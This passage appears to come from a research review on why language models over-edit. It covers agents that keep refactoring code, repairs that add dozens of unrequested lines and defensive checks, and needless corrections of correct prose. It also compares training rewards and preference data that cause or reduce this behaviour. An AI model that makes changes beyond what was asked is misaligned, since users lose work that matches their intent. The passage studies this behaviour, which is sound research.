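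The table shows how many lines four of the models added, deleted or modified in the short programs, as a multiple of the program's original length.

| Model | Average first turn without an edit | Lines changed before it | Lines changed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 5 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Near 10 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Never stopped | 31.0 | None |

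The 31 for GPT-5.4 is a total over ten turns, so it doesn't mean that the programs grew 31-fold. The total also depends on program length, and these programs were short (13 to 229 lines). On the student projects, which had at least 1,395 lines, the same model's total was 0.88. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped editing earliest, but it resumed when the developer kept asking, and it changed more code after first stopping than any other model did.

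Jiang and colleagues call this over-compliance and class it as a form of sycophancy, which earlier research attributes to preference training. But every one of these turns asked for a change, and a developer who repeats a request presumably wants something done, so making a change was not in itself over-editing. The experiment therefore shows mainly that agents seldom refuse a pointless request. Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated developer as "semi-adversarial".

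Their other experiments don't remove this problem. They tried a bare instruction to refactor and a simulated expert with concrete suggestions, but in both cases the agent was still asked to refactor. A better control would be to ask the agent whether the code needed any more work, so that it could stop without refusing. The first round of edits was also useful, since measures of complexity and maintainability improved sharply after it and then levelled off, although dependence between classes kept rising. The original code therefore had room for improvement, and the evidence for over-editing comes from the later turns.

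It would be more telling if agents edited code that they themselves had judged to need no change. Jiang and colleagues report that on the student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it indicated that no change was needed. However, they identified those turns with a keyword search they had tuned to pick out turns without edits, and 28% of the turns it flagged contained edits. They count flagged turns with edits as false alarms when evaluating the search, but as contradictions when evaluating the agents. Some may be real contradictions, but a turn in which an agent makes one last change and then calls the code well structured would also be counted as one.

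A request for more refactoring also doesn't explain the kind of changes the models made. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 methods, classes and similar elements and removed 7. All five models split code into new functions far more often than they merged functions. This could reflect a preference for adding, but splitting up long functions is standard advice, and short programs have little to merge.

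Agents may also keep working when no user is pressing them. *Termination Lag* (2026) saves an agent's patch after every step and later tests the patches to find when a correct one first appeared. According to its subtitle, agents "solve early but stop late". But an agent that can't see the final tests has good reason to keep checking, so late stopping is over-editing only if the extra steps change code needlessly. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which an agent must recognize that a reported issue needs no further work.

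### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

The repair benchmark of Zhu and colleagues shows more clearly what models add, because the known repair is tiny. One of its functions had an off-by-one boundary error, and changing one line made it pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. It passed the same five tests. Among the models that solved this problem in all five attempts, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

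To see what such repairs contain, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 working repairs by five models, all with an excess edit distance of at least 0.5. A repair could belong to several categories:

| Category | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | Fixing a check on numeric input, then adding JSON parsing and tests for infinite values |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | Replacing a simple fruit count with new dictionaries and loops |
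| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Writing one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | Adding a legend, a grid and extra curves to a plot |
| Backup resources | 3.2% | Adding a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

These large repairs are extreme cases, making up only about 6% of the working repairs. GPT-5.5 judged them and also wrote 213 of them. The paper's figures excluding those 213 imply that about 81% of GPT-5.5's large repairs added defensive checks, compared with 53% for the other four models. Judging its own repairs could have inflated GPT-5.5's figure, but five models that labelled a separate sample agreed closely about which repairs contained such checks.

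When GPT-5.5 later labelled all 8,195 working repairs, the mix changed with the size of the edit:

| Excess edit distance | Defensive checks | Rewritten data flow | Added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 13.8% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 34.4% | 11.4% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| 0.5 or more | 67.5% | 66.8% | 23.2% |

Defensive checks are common in both moderate over-edits and the largest ones. Rewritten data flow appears mostly in the largest, partly because rewriting a function's logic necessarily changes many tokens.

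#### Likely code or rewarded thoroughness

The fluency prior could explain much of the rewritten data flow. A model that reads a description of a function can predict how such a function usually looks, and it may write that version instead of repairing the one it was given. This fits with what Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest, that models have one preferred way of writing a program. It also fits the finding in *CROCODIL* that most of the models tested made smaller changes to their own code.

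The prior explains the defensive checks less well. To insert a check, the model has to give the check's first token a higher probability than the next token of the original function. Once the model has written the opening of a test for an invalid input, the rest is easy to predict, so the prior can explain why the model finishes a check more easily than why it starts one. Published libraries contain many such checks, but these functions are only about ten lines long, and nothing about the bug suggests bad inputs.

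Training that rewards thoroughness would also explain the start. A rater who compares two working programs may choose the one that handles more cases, or the plot with a legend. Reinforcement learning on checkable results could also reward thoroughness, because the model often can't see the tests and extra checks may keep it from failing one. If extra checks raised the pass rate from 80% to 82%, training with a weak penalty (a β of 0.02) would multiply the odds of including them by about 2.7. Adding them doesn't seem to help on this benchmark, since models repaired more functions when told to preserve the original code, but the tests used in training may differ.

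So the main evidence that the additions come from rewarding thoroughness is that they look like what such a reward would produce. Reward models don't consistently favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), some picked the correct answer more often when it was verbose and others when it was concise. The word "complete" in the request may also have prompted some of the additions. A more direct test would be to give the repaired functions to a base model and measure the probability it assigns to the start of each addition.

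### False corrections in correct prose

Models also correct prose that contains no errors. *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark for correcting language and facts in Chinese professional writing, includes a set of error-free texts. When given retrieved reference material in one set-up, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 edits per 100 characters in these texts, compared with 0.72 in the reference corrections for the texts with the most errors. The model's rate was 0.39 in an agent-based set-up, down from 1.09 with a comparable method. Changing the set-up, like changing the prompt, can greatly alter how much a model edits without any change to its weights.

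Some of these edits may be mistaken corrections of fact, since the task covers facts as well as language, but they still respond to errors that weren't there. A model biased towards finding mistakes in any text submitted for correction would make such edits even without a preference for smoother wording. Fine-tuning data could create that bias. Staruch and colleagues found that adding correct sentences to the training data raised precision, which suggests that fine-tuning data can also weaken it.

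False corrections in prose are not mainly additions. For determiners and punctuation, the table uses figures from Labib and colleagues to compare how often additions and removals were false.

| Edit | GPT-4o | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a determiner | 19.5% | 19.0% | 26.5% |
| Removing a determiner | 24.0% | 28.2% | 37.6% |
| Adding punctuation | 21.1% | 18.1% | 38.4% |
| Removing punctuation | 41.2% | 42.2% | 70.8% |

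All three models were wrong more often when they removed something than when they added it, though they may still have made more wrong additions in total if they added things more often than they removed them. But the Chinese corrector that Yang and Quan examined made more unneeded deletions than insertions.

### Adding and removing in people and models

People tend to add things when they try to improve something. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021) reports eight experiments in which participants often missed a better solution that involved taking something away. They missed it more often when the instructions didn't hint at removal, when they had only one chance to see the drawback of adding, or when something else demanded their attention. If models share this bias, they could have learned it from human writing in pretraining, from human ratings, or from both.

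Critics of those experiments raise an objection that also applies to the refactoring study. *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* argues that a request to do or make something already implies adding, and points out that the experiments' instructions always put "add" before "subtract".

Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, gave similar tasks to several tuned models that are now old, and conclude that all of them prefer additions. Their results are more mixed than that:

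| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter | All three models wrote "abba" at least 97% of the time, rather than "bb" |
| Make two towers of Lego bricks equal in height | Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a brick; Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time |
| Change a sandwich recipe that contains banana | Llama always just removed the banana; GPT-3.5 usually removed it and added something else |
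| Improve a soup with five ingredients | All three models almost always just added ingredients |
| Improve a summary the model wrote itself | GPT-3.5 shortened it 98% of the time; Mistral 7B lengthened it 59% of the time |

Santagata and De Nobili reversed the order of "add" and "remove" in half of the palindrome prompts, so word order doesn't explain that result. But "abba" is a much more familiar string than "bb", which would favour it even without a bias toward adding. They also told every model to imagine being a regular person in a scientific study, so some answers may imitate human behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

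*Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people more closely. Participants and models either made a grid of filled and empty squares symmetrical or edited a summary of a news article. In the first study, people chose to add 57% of the time and GPT-4 71% of the time. In the second, the figures were 54% for people and 96% for GPT-4o. People added less when removal took fewer steps, whereas GPT-4 added more, though it rarely solved either task correctly.

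GPT-4 lengthened 76% of the summaries when told to edit them and 96% when told to improve them. People in the second study, who saw the verb more often, showed a similar but smaller effect. If GPT-4 learned from raters to prefer visible improvement, that would explain why "improve" leads to longer text. But Uhler and colleagues also cite an analysis by Winter and colleagues in which GPT-3 predicted "adding" more often than "removing" after verbs of change, especially verbs of improvement. The original GPT-3 had no preference training, so if Winter and colleagues used that version, pretraining alone can link improvement with addition.

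### One tendency or several

A tendency to add does not account for all these results, because the same kind of model that pads a ten-line function may shorten a summary or delete correct punctuation. A tendency to make changes accounts for more of them, since models changed correct programs, correct prose and code they had already refactored. But these cases have at least three possible causes: models may tend to treat submitted work as containing errors, to carry out a request rather than refuse it, or to favor fuller or more familiar versions.

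If a single tendency caused all of this, the models that over-edit most in one setting should also do so in others. GPT-5.4 does, making very large edits in both the repair benchmark and the refactoring study, but GPT-5.5 does not. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's excess edit distance in bug repair was about three times that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.299 against 0.094). When refactoring, it changed only slightly more code than Sonnet before its first stop, even though it kept editing for about twice as many turns. How readily a model edits and how much it changes each time appear to be partly separate.

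They may also come from different stages of training. Later training seems to reward thoroughness in code, but a model can be prone to changing correct text without that training, as the base version of Baichuan2 was.

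## What retraining experiments reveal about the cause

Several research groups have trained models to edit less, but their success reveals little about why the models over-edited. A penalty for large edits reduces editing whether the habit came from pretraining or preference training. Retraining experiments are more informative when they change one ingredient, such as the reward or the rejected answers, and keep the rest the same. The results then show which kinds of training can cause over-editing or leave it in place, but not which kinds a particular chatbot went through.

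### Rewarding smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small tuned model, on 4,141 Python programs that they had broken in up to ten places. They then tested it on the same types of bug and on 20 new types, such as "break" in place of "continue".

They compared four methods. Supervised fine-tuning used the known repairs as answers. In a variant called rejection sampling, the model wrote eight repairs of each program and then learned from the three smallest that passed the tests. DPO treated the smallest working repair as the preferred answer and the largest as the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 repairs of each program, and each repair that passed the tests earned

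r = 0.1 − E

where E is its excess edit distance. A failed repair earned −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than one that didn't work. Training then made the repairs that beat the average of their group more likely.

| Training | Repaired, familiar bugs | Excess, familiar bugs | Repaired, new bugs | Excess, new bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 |
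| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to reverse particular kinds of damage, since the fine-tuned model repaired fewer than half of the programs with new bugs. Its score on a general coding benchmark also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. DPO lowered the score to 28.0%, while reinforcement learning left it about the same (33.2%) and generalised best to new bugs. On real bugs in Java, a language not used in the retraining, reinforcement learning cut the model's excess editing from 0.114 to 0.060, although the model repaired only about 7% of those programs both before and after training.

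DPO is a form of preference training. In a separate test with one bug per program, it reduced the excess from the untrained model's 0.089 to 0.013, but the share of programs repaired also fell, from 74.5% to 64.0%. Reinforcement learning reduced the excess to 0.024 and repaired 75.3%. Preference training can therefore make a model edit less when the preferences favour small edits. In this case, the preferences came from a program that measured edit size.

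The researchers also trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, while keeping the model's own weights frozen. An adapter's rank limits how complicated a change it can make. The excess on new bugs was 0.166 at rank 1, 0.087 at rank 16, and 0.051 at rank 64, which is almost the same as with full training. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference the model can learn, not a new coding skill. This fits the evidence from prompts, where many models edit less when a user asks them to.

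The ease of removing over-editing doesn't show that preference training caused it. Liang and colleagues turned LLaMA2-7B into a competitive grammar corrector using adapters with about 1.1% as many weights as the model. An adapter that can do that could presumably also override a habit from pretraining.

### A reward for correctness alone

The most useful result for finding the cause comes from varying the reward. Zhu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with four rewards and tested each model on the new types of bug:

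| What the reward measured | Repaired | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size alone | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Edit size and added complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 |

Adding edit size to the correctness reward cut excess editing by nearly three quarters, and the model repaired slightly more programs. The change in reward caused that difference, since the starting model and the training method were the same.

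The table leaves out the starting model, so it doesn't show whether rewarding correctness alone made the model edit more. Zhu and colleagues give an untrained score of 0.089, but it comes from the one-bug test, which used other programs. That is about half the 0.189 for the correctness reward alone, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the same method can score quite differently on the two tests. Reinforcement learning with the full reward scored 0.024 in the one-bug test and 0.050 in the main one. If the untrained model's score also doubled, it would be about 0.18 in the main test, and the correctness reward would have changed almost nothing. This estimate is only a rough guess, because DPO's score rose sevenfold between the two tests.

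The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had already been instruction-tuned, although the paper calls it the base model. The experiment therefore can't separate habits learned in pretraining from those learned later.

Zhong and colleagues also rewarded small edits, but they measured size against the edit that a human developer had made for the same task. Let D be the number of changed characters plus one, multiplied by the number of changed lines plus one. Their reward is

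execution score / (1 + 0.33 × D of the model's edit / D of the developer's edit)

where the execution score depends on whether the code builds and passes its tests. An edit the same size as the developer's keeps 75% of its execution score, while one with ten times the D keeps 23%. They trained an adapter for Olmo 3 7B, the heaviest editor in their comparison of models' own and foreign code. On functions written by Qwen, its edit size fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on their scale from smallest to largest edit. A strict prompt only reduced it to 0.53. On the tasks that the model solved both before and after training, the fall was smaller, from 0.31 to 0.22.

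The trained model sometimes edited too little. It returned about 20% of the functions unchanged and often failed to update every use of a renamed identifier. The reward partly explains this. An unchanged function gets about 0.6 if it still builds and passes its old tests, compared with 0.75 for a perfect edit the same size as the developer's. When the model is unlikely to get the edit right, leaving the code alone can have the higher expected reward.

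### Correct sentences in the training data

Staruch and colleagues changed how much a model edits prose without using any reward. Adding correct sentences to the fine-tuning data for gemma-2-9b-it raised its precision from 60.7% to 71.4% but lowered its recall. Most of the gain came from putting back the sentences that annotators had left unchanged, which brought precision to 69.0%. The rest came from pairing each corrected sentence with itself, so that "Alice has a cat" appeared once as the correction of "Alice have a cat" and once as a sentence to copy.

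The model's unmatched edits fell from 38 to 26 and then to 21 for every 100 corrections the annotators made, as calculated from precision and recall. The training settings were the same each time. A training set in which every text needs correcting can therefore cause a good deal of over-editing, even if every correction is minimal.

The researchers could also control quite precisely how much the model edited. They trained it first on sentences with errors and then only on correct ones, and varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) in the second stage. From the lowest rate to the highest, precision rose from 65.9% to 79.7%, while recall fell from 58.2% to 24.8%. Training the model to copy correct sentences unchanged made it edit less, so it also missed many real errors.

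In a footnote, Staruch and colleagues report that a version of the same Gemma model with more preference training, using a method called SimPO, did slightly better than the original. If preference training always left a strong habit of over-editing, this version should have been a worse starting point for fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning may have removed any such habit, and the footnote gives no figures.

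### Preferences for and against restraint

Liang and colleagues used preference training to reduce overcorrection. They first fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on ordinary correction data, then had it write several corrections of each training sentence. They used the human reference as the preferred answer and the model's correction furthest from it as the rejected one. In one example, the original sentence is "He might be wanted to guard the national image." The preferred answer changes "be wanted" to "want". The rejected answer leaves that error alone and needlessly changes "might" to "could".

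Ordinary DPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, although two corrections of a sentence usually differ in only a few words. Their method, edit-wise preference optimization, gives more weight to the places where the two answers differ. It scores an answer as

β × Σ wₖ × log[π(yₖ) / π₀(yₖ)]

where yₖ is the k-th token, π₀(yₖ) and π(yₖ) are its probabilities before and after preference training, and wₖ is its weight. For LLaMA2-7B, the first token of each difference had a weight of 8, the rest of the difference 4, and all other tokens 1. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's by a set margin.

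The researchers also tried other choices of rejected answer. The table gives the results on the BEA-2019 test set, with the human reference as the preferred answer throughout.

| Preference training | Rejected answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73.5% | 67.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | Correction furthest from the reference | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Edit-wise | Correction furthest from the reference | 77.4% | 65.9% |
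| Edit-wise | A random correction | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Edit-wise | The unchanged original | 33.8% | 69.9% |

Edit-wise training with the first choice of rejected answer reduced overcorrections from 1,441 to 1,111, while missed errors rose only from 1,918 to 1,945. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs left 1,450 overcorrections, so good pairs alone did not reduce overcorrection. Adding the edit-wise weighting to three other preference-training methods also raised their precision.

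The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that preference data can cause over-editing. After preference training in which the rejected answer was the unchanged original, the model made about 137 unmatched edits for every 100 corrections by the annotators, compared with 24 before. Some of these edits were probably failed attempts to fix real errors, but Liang and colleagues conclude that this training can lead a model to correct sentences blindly.

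These preferences were all correct, since the original sentence contained an error and the reference was better. But the model saw no pairs in which copying was the better answer. When a sentence needed no correction, the reference and the original were identical, so the model could learn nothing from the pair. The same thing could happen with human raters who have no bias toward heavy editing. If nearly every text that users submit for correction contains errors, raters will nearly always be right to prefer an edited version, and the model may learn to avoid returning any text unchanged. To prevent this, a developer would need to include texts that are already correct and reward the model for leaving them alone.

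A reward model can also learn to give restrained edits higher scores. In *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, Li and Wan (2026) had a fine-tuned corrector write eight versions of each sentence. They compared versions in pairs and labeled the one closer to the human reference as better. They trained a reward model on 188,000 such pairs, giving more weight to edited tokens, and then used its scores for reinforcement learning.

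One of their test sentences has two errors, a misplaced word and a stray "not" that makes a student's health bad when it should be good. The reward model gave these scores:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Both errors fixed, as in the reference | 2.30 |
| One error fixed | 1.48 |
| Unchanged | −0.86 |
| Rewritten to praise his "excellent" results and "great" physique | −6.47 |

A simpler reward that only checks for an exact match with the reference would give the same score, zero, to a partial repair, an unchanged sentence and a complete rewrite. On one test set, reinforcement learning with this kind of rule-based reward reached 60.7% precision and 47.0% recall, compared with 69.0% precision and 42.4% recall with the learned reward.

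The training method still mattered. Li and Wan also ran ordinary DPO on the same 188,000 pairs, and it raised F0.5 only from 53.9 to 54.8, while reinforcement learning with their reward model reached 58.6. Ordinary DPO did little for either group's corrector, although it made edits much smaller in the code experiment. Whether preference training increases or reduces over-editing depends on which answers the training pairs favor, and the method affects how well the model learns that preference.

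Li and Wan also compared ways to pick the version closer to the reference. Their reward model picked correctly in 81.3% of held-out pairs, and choosing the version to which Qwen2.5-7B assigned the higher probability was correct in 59.5%. If more probable wording usually conflicted with restrained editing, the second figure should have been below 50%. However, the candidates came from a corrector that had already learned to make small edits, so the test may have included few of the rewrites that a chatbot would produce.

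DeepSeek-R1, a tuned reasoning model, was right in only 57.1% of pairs, even though it was instructed to value changing only what was necessary. Many pairs differed by a single character, and some versions further from the reference may have been equally valid. Still, a developer who replaced human raters with such a model would get preferences with little information about restraint.

### Rewards that ignore edit size

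These experiments suggest a third possibility, that preference training neither teaches over-editing nor removes it. A model would learn the habit of rewriting during pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, and would keep it if later rewards didn't depend on edit size. This would explain why chatbots still change acceptable wording after so much later training.

A reward based only on passing tests doesn't discourage over-editing, since a rewrite and a small fix that both pass get the same reward. Preference training could have the same effect if raters chose between corrections without considering how much each one changed.

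The correctness reward that Zhu and colleagues tested may have worked this way, if the rough estimate of the starting model's excess is right. *QiMeng-PRepair* reports results from before and after training, and they are harder to reconcile with this account. The table gives the figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A "small repair" is a working repair that changes no more lines than the known repair.

| Training | Python, repaired | Python, small repair | Verilog, repaired | Verilog, small repair |
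|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness reward | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and edit-size reward | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

With the correctness reward, the model repaired more programs but made fewer small repairs, especially in Verilog. The formula for the best possible result of training predicts instead that every working repair should gain probability by the same factor at the expense of the failures, so no working repair should become rarer.

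In practice, training adjusts weights that affect how the model repairs every program, so it strengthens general habits rather than setting the probability of each repair separately. If rewriting passes the tests more often on average than patching, the model may start to rewrite even programs that it could have fixed with a small change.

A small change to the reward reversed this, as the last row shows. The second reward gave 1 for a working repair, minus a penalty if the repair was large compared with the model's other working repairs of the same program. The penalty applied only to programs the model already repaired often enough, so that it would not discourage attempts at hard ones. In Verilog, the model then repaired slightly more programs than with the correctness reward, and nearly all of its working repairs were small.

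A chatbot's developer could test whether edit size affects its reward model's scores by using the model to score pairs of corrections that fix the same errors but differ in size. If the larger corrections scored higher on average, that would support the preference-training account. Equal scores would fit the third account, provided the chatbot edited about as heavily before preference training as after it.
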